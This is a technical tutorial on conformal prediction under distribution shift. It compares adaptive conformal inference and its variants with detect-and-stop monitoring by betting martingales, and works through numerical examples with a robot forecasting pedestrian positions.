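# Adaptive conformal inference and detect-and-stop monitoring under distribution shift

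## Prediction sets, distribution shift and the kinds of guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on the output of a predictive model. Before the outcome is known, it produces a set of possible outcomes, called a prediction set, rather than a single guess. The user picks a target miss rate α, say 0.1, and the set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the model fits. This guarantee assumes that new data behave like the data used to calibrate the sets. Engineers who put a learned predictor inside a control loop need protection for when that assumption fails, and there are two kinds. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the size of the sets as outcomes come in. Detect-and-stop monitoring tests for a change in the data and halts the system, or switches it to a fallback, once the evidence is strong enough.

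The running example is a robot on a pavement. Ten times a second it predicts where a nearby pedestrian will be a tenth of a second later, draws a disc around that point, and plans a path that keeps clear of the disc. The disc is the prediction set, and a step at which the pedestrian turns up outside it is a miss. A working planner also needs larger discs for several steps ahead, which are built the same way. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built a planner of this kind in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022). It combines a neural network that forecasts pedestrians' paths with a controller that re-plans as new observations arrive, and they tested it on a simulated self-driving car at a crowded intersection. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends conformal prediction for autonomous systems with learned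 components in general, because the older model-based checks fail on such components.

### Calibrating the disc

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to fit the model and to calibrate the sets. It has four steps.

1. Fit the predictor on one batch of recorded walks, and then leave it alone.
2. Take a second batch of n walks, the calibration data, and compute a nonconformity score for each: a number saying how badly the outcome fits the prediction. For the robot this is the distance between the predicted and the true position.
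3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new prediction, put into the set every outcome whose score would be q or less. With a distance as the score, that is a disc of radius q.

Suppose the errors of 19 calibration walks at a given step, in centimetres, are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 7.0 and 9.5. With α = 0.1 the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest error, 7.0 cm. Eight walks would be too few to support a 90% set, because the formula would require the ninth smallest of eight errors. The convention in that case is to return an infinite disc.

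Suppose the new walk's score is added to the 19 old ones and every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely. Then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20. It exceeds 7.0 cm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, so the disc contains the pedestrian with probability 18/20, the 90% the user wanted. This holds however good or bad the predictor is, but a poor predictor also has large errors on the calibration walks, which make the disc large.

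The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that some dependent data do too. Successive steps of a single walk generally don't, because a pedestrian who has just begun to swerve is probably still swerving a tenth of a second later. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole walk as one data point, so they compare the tenth step of a new walk with the tenth steps of the recorded ones. They also have to assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk, which they argue is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

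### What a shift does to the guarantee

If it starts to rain, people hurry and every prediction error doubles. The disc's radius is still 7.0 cm, so it now misses whenever the error would have been above 3.5 cm in dry weather. Eight of the 19 calibration errors were above 3.5 cm, so the miss rate rises from about one in ten to about four in ten. It stays there because the split conformal rule never revises the radius.

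The same thing can happen without anyone walking differently. Suppose a disc misses adults 5% of the time and children 55% of the time, and adults made 90% of the calibration walks. The overall miss rate is 10%, as intended. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, it is 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a two-group case like this to show how an over-represented easy group biases the quantile downwards. They also show how to correct for this by reweighting the calibration scores according to how much more or less common each kind of case has become. A robot that has just turned a corner can't do this, because it neither knows those ratios nor has the data to estimate them.

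Frequent recalibration is not a sure cure either. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a conformal method that recomputed its quantile every day from the previous 1,250 trading days. During the 2008 financial crisis it still failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, presumably because most of its window was made up of calmer years. (They chose the four stocks they display, out of twelve, because the failure was plain there, so the example shows that such failures occur and not how often.)

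### Four statements that sound alike

Papers on conformal planning tend to describe the result as safe. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), for instance, concludes that the method can be a foundation for "provably safe motion planning under uncertainty". How reassuring this is depends on what has been proved. There are at least four possible guarantees, and "90% coverage" could refer to any of the first three.

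- **Marginal coverage** is the probability that the set contains the outcome at one given step, averaged over the new outcome and over the calibration data the user might have drawn.
- **Training-conditional coverage** is the probability that the next set contains the outcome, given all the data seen so far. Only the next outcome is still uncertain.
- **Long-run coverage** is the number of steps without a miss divided by the number of steps, over the whole run. It is a frequency, counted on the data that actually occurred.
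- **The probability of no miss in an episode** is the chance that every set contains its outcome, from the first step to the last of one bounded use of the system, such as a single crossing of a square.

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over calibration sets as well as test points, but the robot's owner calibrates only once and keeps the resulting radius. For independent data from a continuous distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage of that radius follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 19 calibration walks and a 90% target, coverage averages 90%, but its standard deviation is more than six percentage points, and there is about one chance in twelve that it is below 80%. With 999 walks the standard deviation is roughly one point. If the calibration set is unlucky, more fresh walks will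 not correct the shortfall, because long-run coverage settles at the training-conditional coverage for that radius.

If each new outcome is added to the calibration data and the data are exchangeable, misses at different steps are statistically independent, provided there are no ties and the score treats past data points alike. Long-run coverage then does converge to 1 − α. Training-conditional coverage also gets close to the target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) quotes a bound for independent data under which it is off by less than two percentage points on average after a thousand outcomes. The first three statements are therefore nearly equivalent on well-behaved data, which may be why people use them interchangeably.

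Under a shift, the four kinds of coverage can differ. Long-run coverage is the only one that a method can guarantee with no assumption about where the data come from, because it depends only on a count of how often the sets contain the outcome, and a rule that tracks the count can correct it. But it is a weak guarantee, as Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) show in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* with a deliberately useless procedure whose sets are always either empty or the whole line. The robot could do the same by issuing the entire pavement as its prediction set on nine steps out of every ten and the empty set on the tenth. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90%, but its training-conditional coverage would be 100% on nine steps and zero on the tenth, and the sets would carry no information about the pedestrian. Liang and colleagues distinguish the gap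 between average coverage and the target from the average of the gaps at each step. They prefer to score methods by the second, summing the distance between training-conditional coverage and the target over all steps. If that sum grows more slowly than the number of steps, average coverage must also approach the target, but the reverse does not hold.

The two guarantees conflict to some degree. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, an ideal set with exactly a 10% chance of a miss at every step, independently, would produce 3,600 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 57. A rule that has to keep the count closer to 3,600 than that must sometimes issue a set it otherwise should not, only to correct the count. Gui and colleagues prove that the conflict depends on how fast the permitted error in the count grows with the number of steps. If it grows at least as fast as the square root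 of that number, one method can stay within the limit on every sequence and still match split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, on independent data. A tighter limit reduces accuracy at individual steps.

Marginal and long-run coverage do not determine the chance of completing an episode without a miss. A ten-second crossing has 100 steps. If each step has 90% marginal coverage and the misses are independent, the chance of a crossing without a miss is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. If instead one crossing in ten misses at every step and the others never miss, the chance is 90%, although marginal and long-run coverage are the same. To get a guarantee for the whole mission, Lindemann and colleagues divide the failure probability they will accept by the number of steps and calibrate each disc to the resulting miss rate. The chances of a miss at the separate steps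 then add up to no more than the accepted total, however the misses depend on one another. This gives a guarantee for an episode, but the probability is still averaged over calibration sets, and the method needs a lot of data. To keep the chance of any miss in 100 steps to 10%, each disc needs a miss rate of 0.1%, and its radius is infinite with fewer than 999 calibration walks. The guarantee also requires old and new walks to be exchangeable, so it too fails in the rain.

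### Two responses to a shift

The adaptive response aims to control the number of misses. In adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced, the prediction sets grow a little after each miss and shrink a little after each hit, so that long-run coverage ends up on target for any sequence of data. The system keeps running through a shift, and nobody has to decide whether one has occurred. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the idea to robots, with a planner that builds its safety constraints online from adaptive regions around moving agents. Under an arbitrary shift, ACI guarantees only the long-run frequency, and this guarantee is as loose as in the nine-and-one example unless one assumes more about the data.

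Detect-and-stop monitoring keeps the original guarantee and tests whether its assumption still holds. As long as the data are exchangeable, the rank of each new score among the earlier ones is equally likely to be high or low, so a long run of high ranks is evidence that something has changed. The monitor accumulates this evidence, usually with a conformal test martingale, and when the total crosses a threshold, the robot stops or switches to a simpler, more cautious controller. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm while the data remain exchangeable. During the detection delay, between the change and the alarm, the robot keeps using discs that are too small. Stopping must also be safe, which it usually is for a robot on a pavement but not for an aircraft about to land.

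### A miss is not yet an accident

Regulators and operators ultimately want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top-level claim is about harm to people, and a statement about coverage can be only part of the support for it.

The planner of Lindemann and colleagues shows how misses relate to violations. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian. The planner then keeps it at least 57 cm from the predicted position, which is half a metre plus the disc's radius. If the pedestrian is inside the disc, the true distance is at least half a metre, so there is no violation without a miss. A miss does not always lead to a violation, and Lindemann and colleagues do not claim that it does. Suppose the prediction is off by 9.5 cm, which puts the pedestrian 2.5 cm outside the disc. If the robot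 was at its closest permitted distance and the whole error was towards it, the gap is 47.5 cm, which breaks the rule but is not a collision. If the error was in the other direction, or the robot was across the street, the miss has no consequence. The probability of a miss is therefore an upper bound on the probability that a wrong prediction leads to a violation, and often a very loose one.

The looseness depends on whether the misses are isolated or consecutive. The robot gets a new observation and replans within a tenth of a second of a single miss. If it misses ten times in a row, it spends a full second steering around the wrong places, and a pedestrian walks more than a metre in that time.

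A run without misses also does not rule out an accident by itself. The proof requires that the planner can find a path satisfying its constraints, and Lindemann and colleagues warn that large discs may leave it without one. For example, a disc the size of the pavement can never miss, but it leaves the robot no path to take.

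## The case for adapting without detecting the shift

Rain is easy to name and starts at a definite time, but much of what changes around the robot is harder to name or date. The light fades, dirt builds up on the lens, the crowd thins out after the shops close, and an engineer retrains the model that finds pedestrians in the camera image. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani list similar causes, such as seasons, retrained upstream models and changes in users' behaviour, and write that these regularly affect models in production. If so, shift is the normal condition of a deployed system. A method that must first decide whether a shift has occurred needs a stable period to compare with, and there may never have been one.

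Earlier conformal methods for shifted data required the user to know something about the shift. Reweighting the calibration scores requires the ratios that the robot lacks, and Gibbs and Candès note that it also requires the relation between situation and outcome to stay the same. They also discuss an alternative, making every set conservative enough for any shift up to a certain size, but the user must pick that size in advance.

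A robot that sees each outcome a tenth of a second after predicting it can use that feedback to adjust its discs. Whatever caused a shift, the discs miss too often or too seldom, and changing the nominal miss rate usually corrects this. To get 10% misses in the rain, for instance, the robot may have to set the nominal rate to 2%. Recent hits and misses indicate whether the rate in use is too high or too low. Gibbs and Candès therefore reduce the problem to tracking one changing number, without trying to identify what caused the shift.

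### The update rule, step by step

ACI replaces the fixed α of split conformal prediction with a working level α(t), which usually starts at α. The robot builds each disc as before but with α(t) in place of α, so a lower level means a larger disc. When the pedestrian's true position comes in, err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the next level is

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With a target miscoverage rate of 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits cancel one miss.

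In this example, the 19 calibration errors come from dry weather, but it has just begun to rain and new errors are twice as large. The table uses γ = 0.05, ten times the value Gibbs and Candès chose, to make the adjustments visible.

| Step | Working level | Rank of the error used | Radius | New error | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18th | 7.0 cm | 5.2 cm | hit | 0.105 |
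| 2 | 0.105 | 18th | 7.0 cm | 8.8 cm | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 19th | 9.5 cm | 6.2 cm | hit | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 19th | 9.5 cm | 10.6 cm | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 20th (none) | infinite | 7.4 cm | hit | 0.025 |

The disc stays infinite through step 10. By step 11, six hits have brought the level back to 0.050, and the radius is 9.5 cm again.

The robot needs a radius of about 14 cm in the rain, twice the old one, but the rule can't produce it because any finite radius it chooses must be one of the recorded errors, and the largest of those is 9.5 cm. About a quarter of the wet-weather errors are larger than that, so at least a quarter of the finite discs miss. Infinite discs never miss, so the long-run miss rate can be 10% only if finite discs make up no more than about 40% of the run. On the remaining steps the disc is infinite. More calibration data would reduce the problem.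 So would regularly refitting the model and the scores on recent observations, as Gibbs and Candès advise, because this would add wet-weather errors to the list.

### Why the average comes out right

The proof of the long-run guarantee is short. It first shows that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ. If the level falls below 0, the prediction set becomes the whole space and must contain the true outcome, so the next update raises the level. If the level rises above 1, the set is empty and can't contain the true outcome, so the next update lowers the level.

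The second part adds up the updates. Every step contributes γα and every miss takes away γ, so after T steps

α(T + 1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses).

All the intermediate levels have dropped out. Rearranging gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α(1) − α(T + 1)) / (Tγ),

and because α(T + 1) lies in the interval just described,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

With α = α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in the original experiments, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. The bound guarantees that the average is within 0.01 of the target only after 18,100 steps, which take half an hour for the robot and more than 70 years for a daily forecast of share prices. For the first 181 steps, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any possible average.

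Most of the 181 allows for too few misses, not too many. Misses can exceed their target number only in proportion to how far the level has fallen, and the level starts at 0.1 and can't go below −0.005. The number of misses is therefore never more than 21 above αT, but it can be up to 181 below. If only an excess of misses matters, three and a half minutes are enough to ensure that the miss rate is at most 0.01 above α.

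A larger step size tightens the bound. In *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) solve the formula for the step size that gives a chosen accuracy in a run of known length. For an accuracy of 0.01 in 1,000 steps, the step size is 0.1. But a single miss then lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the disc infinite if there are fewer than 99 calibration walks.

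Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is roughly the best possible just after the start, unless we assume the starting level is good. They support this with a simplified model that ignores the randomness of individual misses. If the right level is 0.02 and the working level starts at 0.1, the miss rate in this model begins at about 17%. With γ = 0.005, the excess over 10% halves every 150 steps, or 15 seconds. With γ = 0.05, it halves every 1.5 seconds.

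### What the proof uses and what it leaves out

The proof requires the robot to learn each outcome before it issues the next set, so late or missing outcomes need separate treatment. It also requires the two extreme sets to be available. A planner that caps the radius at two metres because it can't use an infinite disc loses the guarantee, unless every possible error is less than two metres.

The bound requires nothing else of the data or the predictor. It holds even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses the pedestrian's position at every step. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström point out that the proof also uses no property of conformal prediction. If a method returns the whole space at levels of 0 and below and the empty set at levels of 1 and above, its sets at the levels in between can be completely random and the same bound holds. A robot that ignored its camera and drew discs at random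 would still reach 90% long-run coverage, because its level would fall until it drew infinite discs often enough to reach that rate.

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström argue that a confidence level means something only if the sets are nested, so that a set issued at 95% confidence contains the one issued at 90%. They don't recommend random sets, but many ordinary methods produce nested sets without any conformal calibration. They found that on data known not to be exchangeable, the conformal step added little to such methods in online use except computing time. In batch use, leaving it out freed the calibration data for training and could make the sets smaller, mainly when data were scarce. They ask for studies on more data sets before anyone treats these findings as general.

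ACI is appealing in large part because its requirements are weak, so an engineer has almost nothing to verify before relying on its average coverage. Showing that the prediction sets are also good at individual steps requires either assumptions or experiments.

### A result about individual steps

Gibbs and Candès supply the assumptions in their Theorem 4.2. They model the surroundings as a Markov chain, which is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The robot doesn't observe the state, which might be dry, wet or school just out. Each state has its own distribution of data, and given the states, the data at different steps are independent. The theorem further assumes that

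- the score and the calibration data stay fixed;
- the process has run long enough for the working level and the state to have settled into a joint stationary distribution;
- in every state some level α\* between 0 and 1 gives a miss rate of exactly α;
- a change in the level changes the miss rate by at most L times as much.

Let M(t) be the miss rate at step t, given the current state and working level, and let D be the average distance that α\* moves from one step to the next. Then

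expected value of (M(t) − α)² ≤ L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the working level and α\*. On average, each update reduces this distance, and reduces it more when the miss rate is further off target. The randomness of a single hit or miss adds at most γ², and the movement of α\* adds a term proportional to D. Over a long run the decreases and increases must balance, which gives the bound. Its first term is the error from lagging behind, which falls as γ grows, and its second is the error from reacting to chance, which rises with γ. The best compromise is γ = √(2D), so a faster-changing environment needs a larger step.

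Suppose α\* moves by 0.1 once every 10,000 steps, or about every 17 minutes. Then D is 0.00001 and the best γ is about 0.0045. In the ideal case, where L is 1, the upper bound on the root-mean-square gap between the miss rate and its 10% target is 6.7 percentage points. Even if nothing changes, the second term alone is five points at γ = 0.005. The true gaps may be smaller than these upper limits, but the theorem does not guarantee a miss rate near 10% at every step.

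Gibbs and Candès don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly anywhere, though they consider the result representative of how ACI behaves. The robot with 19 dry-weather errors violates the assumptions in the rain, because its miss rate jumps from about a quarter to zero as the level falls, so no level gives a 10% miss rate. The theorem also doesn't cover Gibbs and Candès's own experiments, because they refit the score and its quantiles as data arrive.

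### The experiments of 2021

The share-price study in which regular recalibration failed on Fannie Mae was also the first test of ACI. The forecasts came from GARCH(1,1), a standard econometric model that predicts a day's variance from the previous day's squared return and predicted variance. The score was the forecast error divided by the forecast. Gibbs and Candès compared ACI with otherwise identical sets whose level was fixed at 0.1, and measured local coverage, the share of hits in a moving window of 500 trading days. For comparison, they plotted the same average for simulated misses that occurred independently 10% of the time. On the four stocks they display, local coverage strayed far from 90% with the fixed level but stayed within the range of the simulated sequence with ACI, even for Fannie Mae in 2008. ACI also did well on the other eight stocks.

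Ten misses in a row lower a two-year (500-day) average of coverage by less than two points from its expected value, so short bad spells might not be visible in the plots.

In a second version, Gibbs and Candès used the plain forecast error as the score, without dividing by the forecast. ACI's local coverage then swung much more widely around 90%, and a larger γ only partly helped. Plain errors grow when markets become volatile, so the right level moves a long way, while relative errors stay fairly stable. So although the long-run guarantee needs no model of the shift, ACI works much better when the designer has found a score that changes little as conditions change.

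Their other experiment used the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* predicted vote totals by county on election night with a conformal method. Counties don't report in random order, since eastern ones report before western ones and large cities tend to be late. Gibbs and Candès reproduced the core of the method for about 3,000 counties. They predicted Joe Biden's votes from each county's demographic make-up and its Democratic vote in 2016, starting after the first 500 counties. With a fixed level, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone. With ACI, coverage stayed near 90% and fluctuated about as much as it would if misses were independent. The order of the counties was partly artificial, because they sorted them by time zone and shuffled them within each zone, which leaves out the delay of the cities. Gibbs and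 Candès write that two domains are too few to tell which real shifts ACI can handle.

### Replacing infinite sets with a controller

Later work keeps the idea of correcting after every outcome and repairs particular faults. One fault is the jump to an infinite disc. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid it, in their work on PID control, by adjusting the radius q directly instead of the level:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α).

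This rule is called quantile tracking. With η = 1 cm, a miss adds 9 mm to the radius and a hit subtracts 1 mm, so in the rain the disc can grow from 7 cm to 14 cm and stay near that size. If no score is larger than b, the average miss rate over T steps is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α, which is 51/T for errors of at most 50 cm. The robot can run the rule without knowing b, but the proof assumes that b exists. ACI is the same rule applied to a score's rank instead of the score itself. Ranks always lie between 0 and 1, so ACI works for errors of any size, but it must return an infinite set when the required rank exceeds 1.

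Angelopoulos and colleagues compared ACI and the tracker on daily forecasts of Amazon's share price, using four forecasting models. Coverage was between 88.7% and 90.6% throughout. ACI produced some infinite sets with every model, while the tracker produced none. Depending on the model, the longest run of misses lasted 5 to 21 days with ACI and 3 to 9 days with the tracker. A step size of 0.1 brought ACI's coverage to within 0.2 percentage points of 90%, but more than half of its sets were then infinite with two of the models.

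The tracker is the first part of a scheme modelled on the PID controller, a common engineering device that corrects a process in proportion to its present error (P), its accumulated error (I) and its trend (D). The second part, the integrator, adds a correction that depends on the total excess of misses so far and grows steeply when the excess becomes large. On Google's share price, with a deliberately small η, the tracker alone covered only 81.7% of outcomes with one of the models and once missed 106 days in a row. With the integrator added, coverage was 89.7% and the longest run of misses was 10 days. The integrator also extends the guarantee to unbounded scores, but again only by issuing an infinite set when the excess passes a limit.

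The third part is a second model, the scorecaster, which predicts how large the next errors will be. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. The official ensemble forecast's 80% prediction intervals missed eight times in one ten-week stretch of the winter wave of 2020–21. The PID version missed three times, because the scorecaster had learned from errors in other states where the wave came at a similar time.

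A scorecaster is a model of the shift, which the adaptive approach was supposed to make unnecessary. But the long-run guarantee doesn't depend on it, so a bad scorecaster reduces accuracy at individual steps without affecting long-run coverage. The loss can be large. In *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the Amazon prices with a simple autoregressive forecaster. The PID intervals averaged 59 wide, against 19 for plain quantile tracking, at nearly the same coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves warn of this and advise designing a scorecaster as carefully as the forecaster.

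### Counting more than misses

All these rules treat a pedestrian one millimetre outside the disc and one a metre outside it as the same event. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace the miss with any bounded loss. They adjust a parameter θ, which enlarges the sets as it grows, by

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + γ(loss(t) − r),

where r is the average loss the user accepts. The proof resembles that for ACI. It requires that a large enough θ gives the full set and a small enough one the empty set, and that the loss is below r for the full set and above r for the empty one. The average loss then converges to r on any sequence of data, with an error proportional to 1/T. For the robot, the loss could be the distance by which the pedestrian is outside the disc, capped at half a metre, which is closer to what matters for a collision than a count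 of misses.

Feldman and colleagues' main example is a driving task in which a network estimates the distance of every pixel in a camera image. The loss is the share of pixels whose true distance lies outside the predicted interval, with a target of 20%. Average coverage was 80.00%, but in more than 19% of the images, coverage in the central region was below 60%, and for a car the centre may matter more than the edges. They therefore extend the method to several losses, so that the user can also limit how often coverage in the centre is too low. The user still has to choose the losses, and the guarantee covers only those.

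Wu and colleagues also use the size of each error, but they still target the rate of misses. Their update adds to quantile tracking a term that depends on the distance between the score and the threshold. The term is small for a near miss, grows to a peak as the distance increases, and then shrinks for very large errors so that one outlier doesn't inflate the following sets. If the robot used their standard setting with distances in centimetres, it would enlarge the disc by 1.12η after a miss by 1.5 cm and by 0.93η after a miss by 5 cm, compared with 0.9η for either miss under quantile tracking alone. After a hit with 1.5 cm to spare, it would shrink the disc by 0.32η instead of 0.1η.

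On the Amazon prices with the autoregressive forecaster, this reduced the average width from 19.1 to 17.1, while coverage fell from 89.9% to 89.5%. On synthetic data with two abrupt changes, the reduction was about 4%. The theory is less convincing than these results. One theorem guarantees at most one miss in any ten consecutive steps for α = 0.1, but it requires η to be more than 20 times the largest possible error. With errors of up to 50 cm, a single miss would then enlarge the disc by over nine metres, and the robot would again get nine useless discs followed by a miss. The other theorem allows ordinary step sizes, but its bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with time. In the setting used for the experiments, that term is at least a quarter of the largest possible score, so on the share prices the bound doesn't restrict coverage at all.

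### Revising old errors

ACI adjusts the level but leaves the list of past errors unchanged. After an abrupt change, most of that list consists of errors an outdated model made on outdated data. Regular refitting improves new predictions, but the old errors stay in the list until they drop out of the window. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all of them at every step. For each point in a recent window, they compute the error the current model would make if it were fitted to all the other points in the window. Refitting the model separately for each point would take hundreds of fits per step. For certain regression methods, including kernel ridge regression, a formula gives all these errors from a single fit, and the computation time per step grows with the square of the window length instead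 of the fourth power.

The long-run guarantee still holds, because it depends only on how the level responds to hits and misses. In a simulation with one abrupt change, recomputing the errors reduced the average interval width by 30%, from 4.13 to 2.89, with the same regression method. That was the largest reduction for plain ACI; in the other simulation it was 19%. Part of the reduction came from bringing coverage closer to the target. In the first simulation, where the target was 90%, the ordinary version covered 95.5% of outcomes and the new one covered 90.5%. Jun and Ohn also found narrower intervals when they combined their method with four other rules that adjust the level, including some that tune the step size automatically.

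A robot whose forecaster is a large neural network can't use the method as it stands, because the formula holds only for a limited class of models. The user also has to choose the window length, and Jun and Ohn report that long windows gave overly wide intervals while short ones could miss the target coverage.

### Smaller steps in quiet periods

Even without a shift, a fixed step size keeps the threshold moving. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove an extreme form of this for independent data from one distribution, a fixed score and a rational α. The next set has no chance of containing the outcome at infinitely many steps and is certain to contain it at infinitely many others, because chance eventually carries the threshold past each end of the range of scores. Such steps may still be very rare. With η = 1 cm, quantile tracking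 would need more than 60 hits almost in a row, with smaller and smaller discs, to shrink the robot's 7 cm disc below the smallest calibration error. The everyday drawback is the jitter that also appears in the second term of Theorem 4.2.

One remedy is to shrink the step size over time, slightly faster than 1/√t. On independent data from one distribution, the threshold then converges to the correct quantile, and if the scores are continuous, the probability of a miss at time t converges to α. Long-run coverage still converges to 1 − α on arbitrary data, but more slowly. If the step size starts at 1 cm and shrinks as t^(−0.6), and prediction errors are at most 50 cm, the worst-case gap between average coverage and 1 − α after an hour is 0.77, compared with 0.0014 for a fixed step size. A larger initial step size would reduce the 0.77, but not to 0.0014.

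Decaying steps adapt too slowly if it starts to rain after that hour. The step is by then about 1/540 of its original size, and a miss enlarges the disc by less than 0.02 mm, so the robot would have to miss more than 4,000 times to get from 7 cm to 14 cm. The comparison by Wu and colleagues gave mixed results. On the Amazon prices, with a forecaster called Prophet, the average width was 97 with decaying steps and 55 with fixed ones, but decaying steps did slightly better on the synthetic data with two changes.

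In the paper on decaying steps, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any sequence of positive step sizes. The steps may shrink while the data look stable and jump back up when they don't. Average coverage still converges if these resets become rare relative to the length of the run and the steps don't shrink too quickly in between. They suggest a reset whenever the user believes the distribution may have shifted, but ACI was meant to spare the user that judgment.

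## The case for detecting the shift and stopping

Resetting the step size after a shift requires someone to notice the shift. Detect-and-stop monitoring uses a statistical test to do this. The robot's 90% guarantee for a 7 cm disc is based on walks recorded on dry pavement. If people walk differently in the rain, those recordings are no longer good evidence about the disc. Supporters of detect-and-stop monitoring argue that when the test detects such a shift, the robot should stop relying on the guarantee until someone has new evidence, rather than only adjust its discs.

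Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, argue this way about formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification. Such a proof concerns a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, so a discrepancy between the model and the world can weaken or invalidate the proof. They want a monitor to run alongside the system and alert a supervisory controller or a human authority when a discrepancy is likely. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, criticise the hope that users can calibrate a threshold once and rely on it indefinitely. They also cite an argument that an effective model should change the world around it, so a shift can be a sign of success. For example, pedestrians who learn that the robot always gives way may start to cut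 in front of it.

An adaptive rule would enlarge the discs in the rain, but this corrects only the miss rate. The engineers may also have used dry-weather tests to set the robot's braking distance and top speed, which the rule doesn't adjust. A miss rate of 10% doesn't show that the forecaster still works, because ACI reaches that rate even with random discs.

Stopping also has drawbacks. Timans and colleagues mention a halted production line and loans that a bank refuses by default. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that frequent false alarms tire operators and erode their trust in the system. The theory of monitoring therefore starts with a limit on false alarms.

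### Betting on misses

Suppose the monitor is testing the claim that the robot's discs miss at most 10% of the time. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and at every step stakes all of it on a bet against this claim. The bet must be fair, meaning its expected payoff per unit staked is at most 1 if the claim is true.

A simple fair bet uses a higher miss rate, say 0.5, and multiplies the wealth by the probability of each outcome under that rate divided by its probability under the claimed rate of 0.1. A miss then multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a hit multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. If the true miss rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1. The wealth can grow for a while by luck, but the expected profit is positive only if the claim is false.

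The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1,000. In this short run it does so at the eighth step:

| Step | Outcome | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | miss | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | hit | 0.556 | 2.8 |
| 3 | miss | 5 | 13.9 |
| 4 | miss | 5 | 69.4 |
| 5 | hit | 0.556 | 38.6 |
| 6 | miss | 5 | 193 |
| 7 | miss | 5 | 965 |
| 8 | miss | 5 | 4,823 |

Six misses in eight steps is more than the rain usually causes. With four misses in ten, the natural logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.29 per step on average, and an alarm takes two to three seconds if the wealth starts at 1.

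### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 1,000 comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It applies to any process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value, given the past, no higher than its current value. Statisticians call such a process a test supermartingale, or a test martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one. Under the inequality, the probability that the process ever reaches b is at most 1/b.

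To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches b. Fair bets can't raise the expected wealth above 1, whatever the stopping rule. If a share P of all runs reaches b, those runs contribute at least b × P to the expected wealth, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So b × P is at most 1.

With b = 1,000, the chance that the robot ever raises a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long it runs. Repeated ordinary tests don't have this property. If the robot ran a separate test at each step, with a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand each time, it would raise one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Hennhöfer and colleagues make the same point about screening many observations at once, where small individual risks add up to many false alarms.

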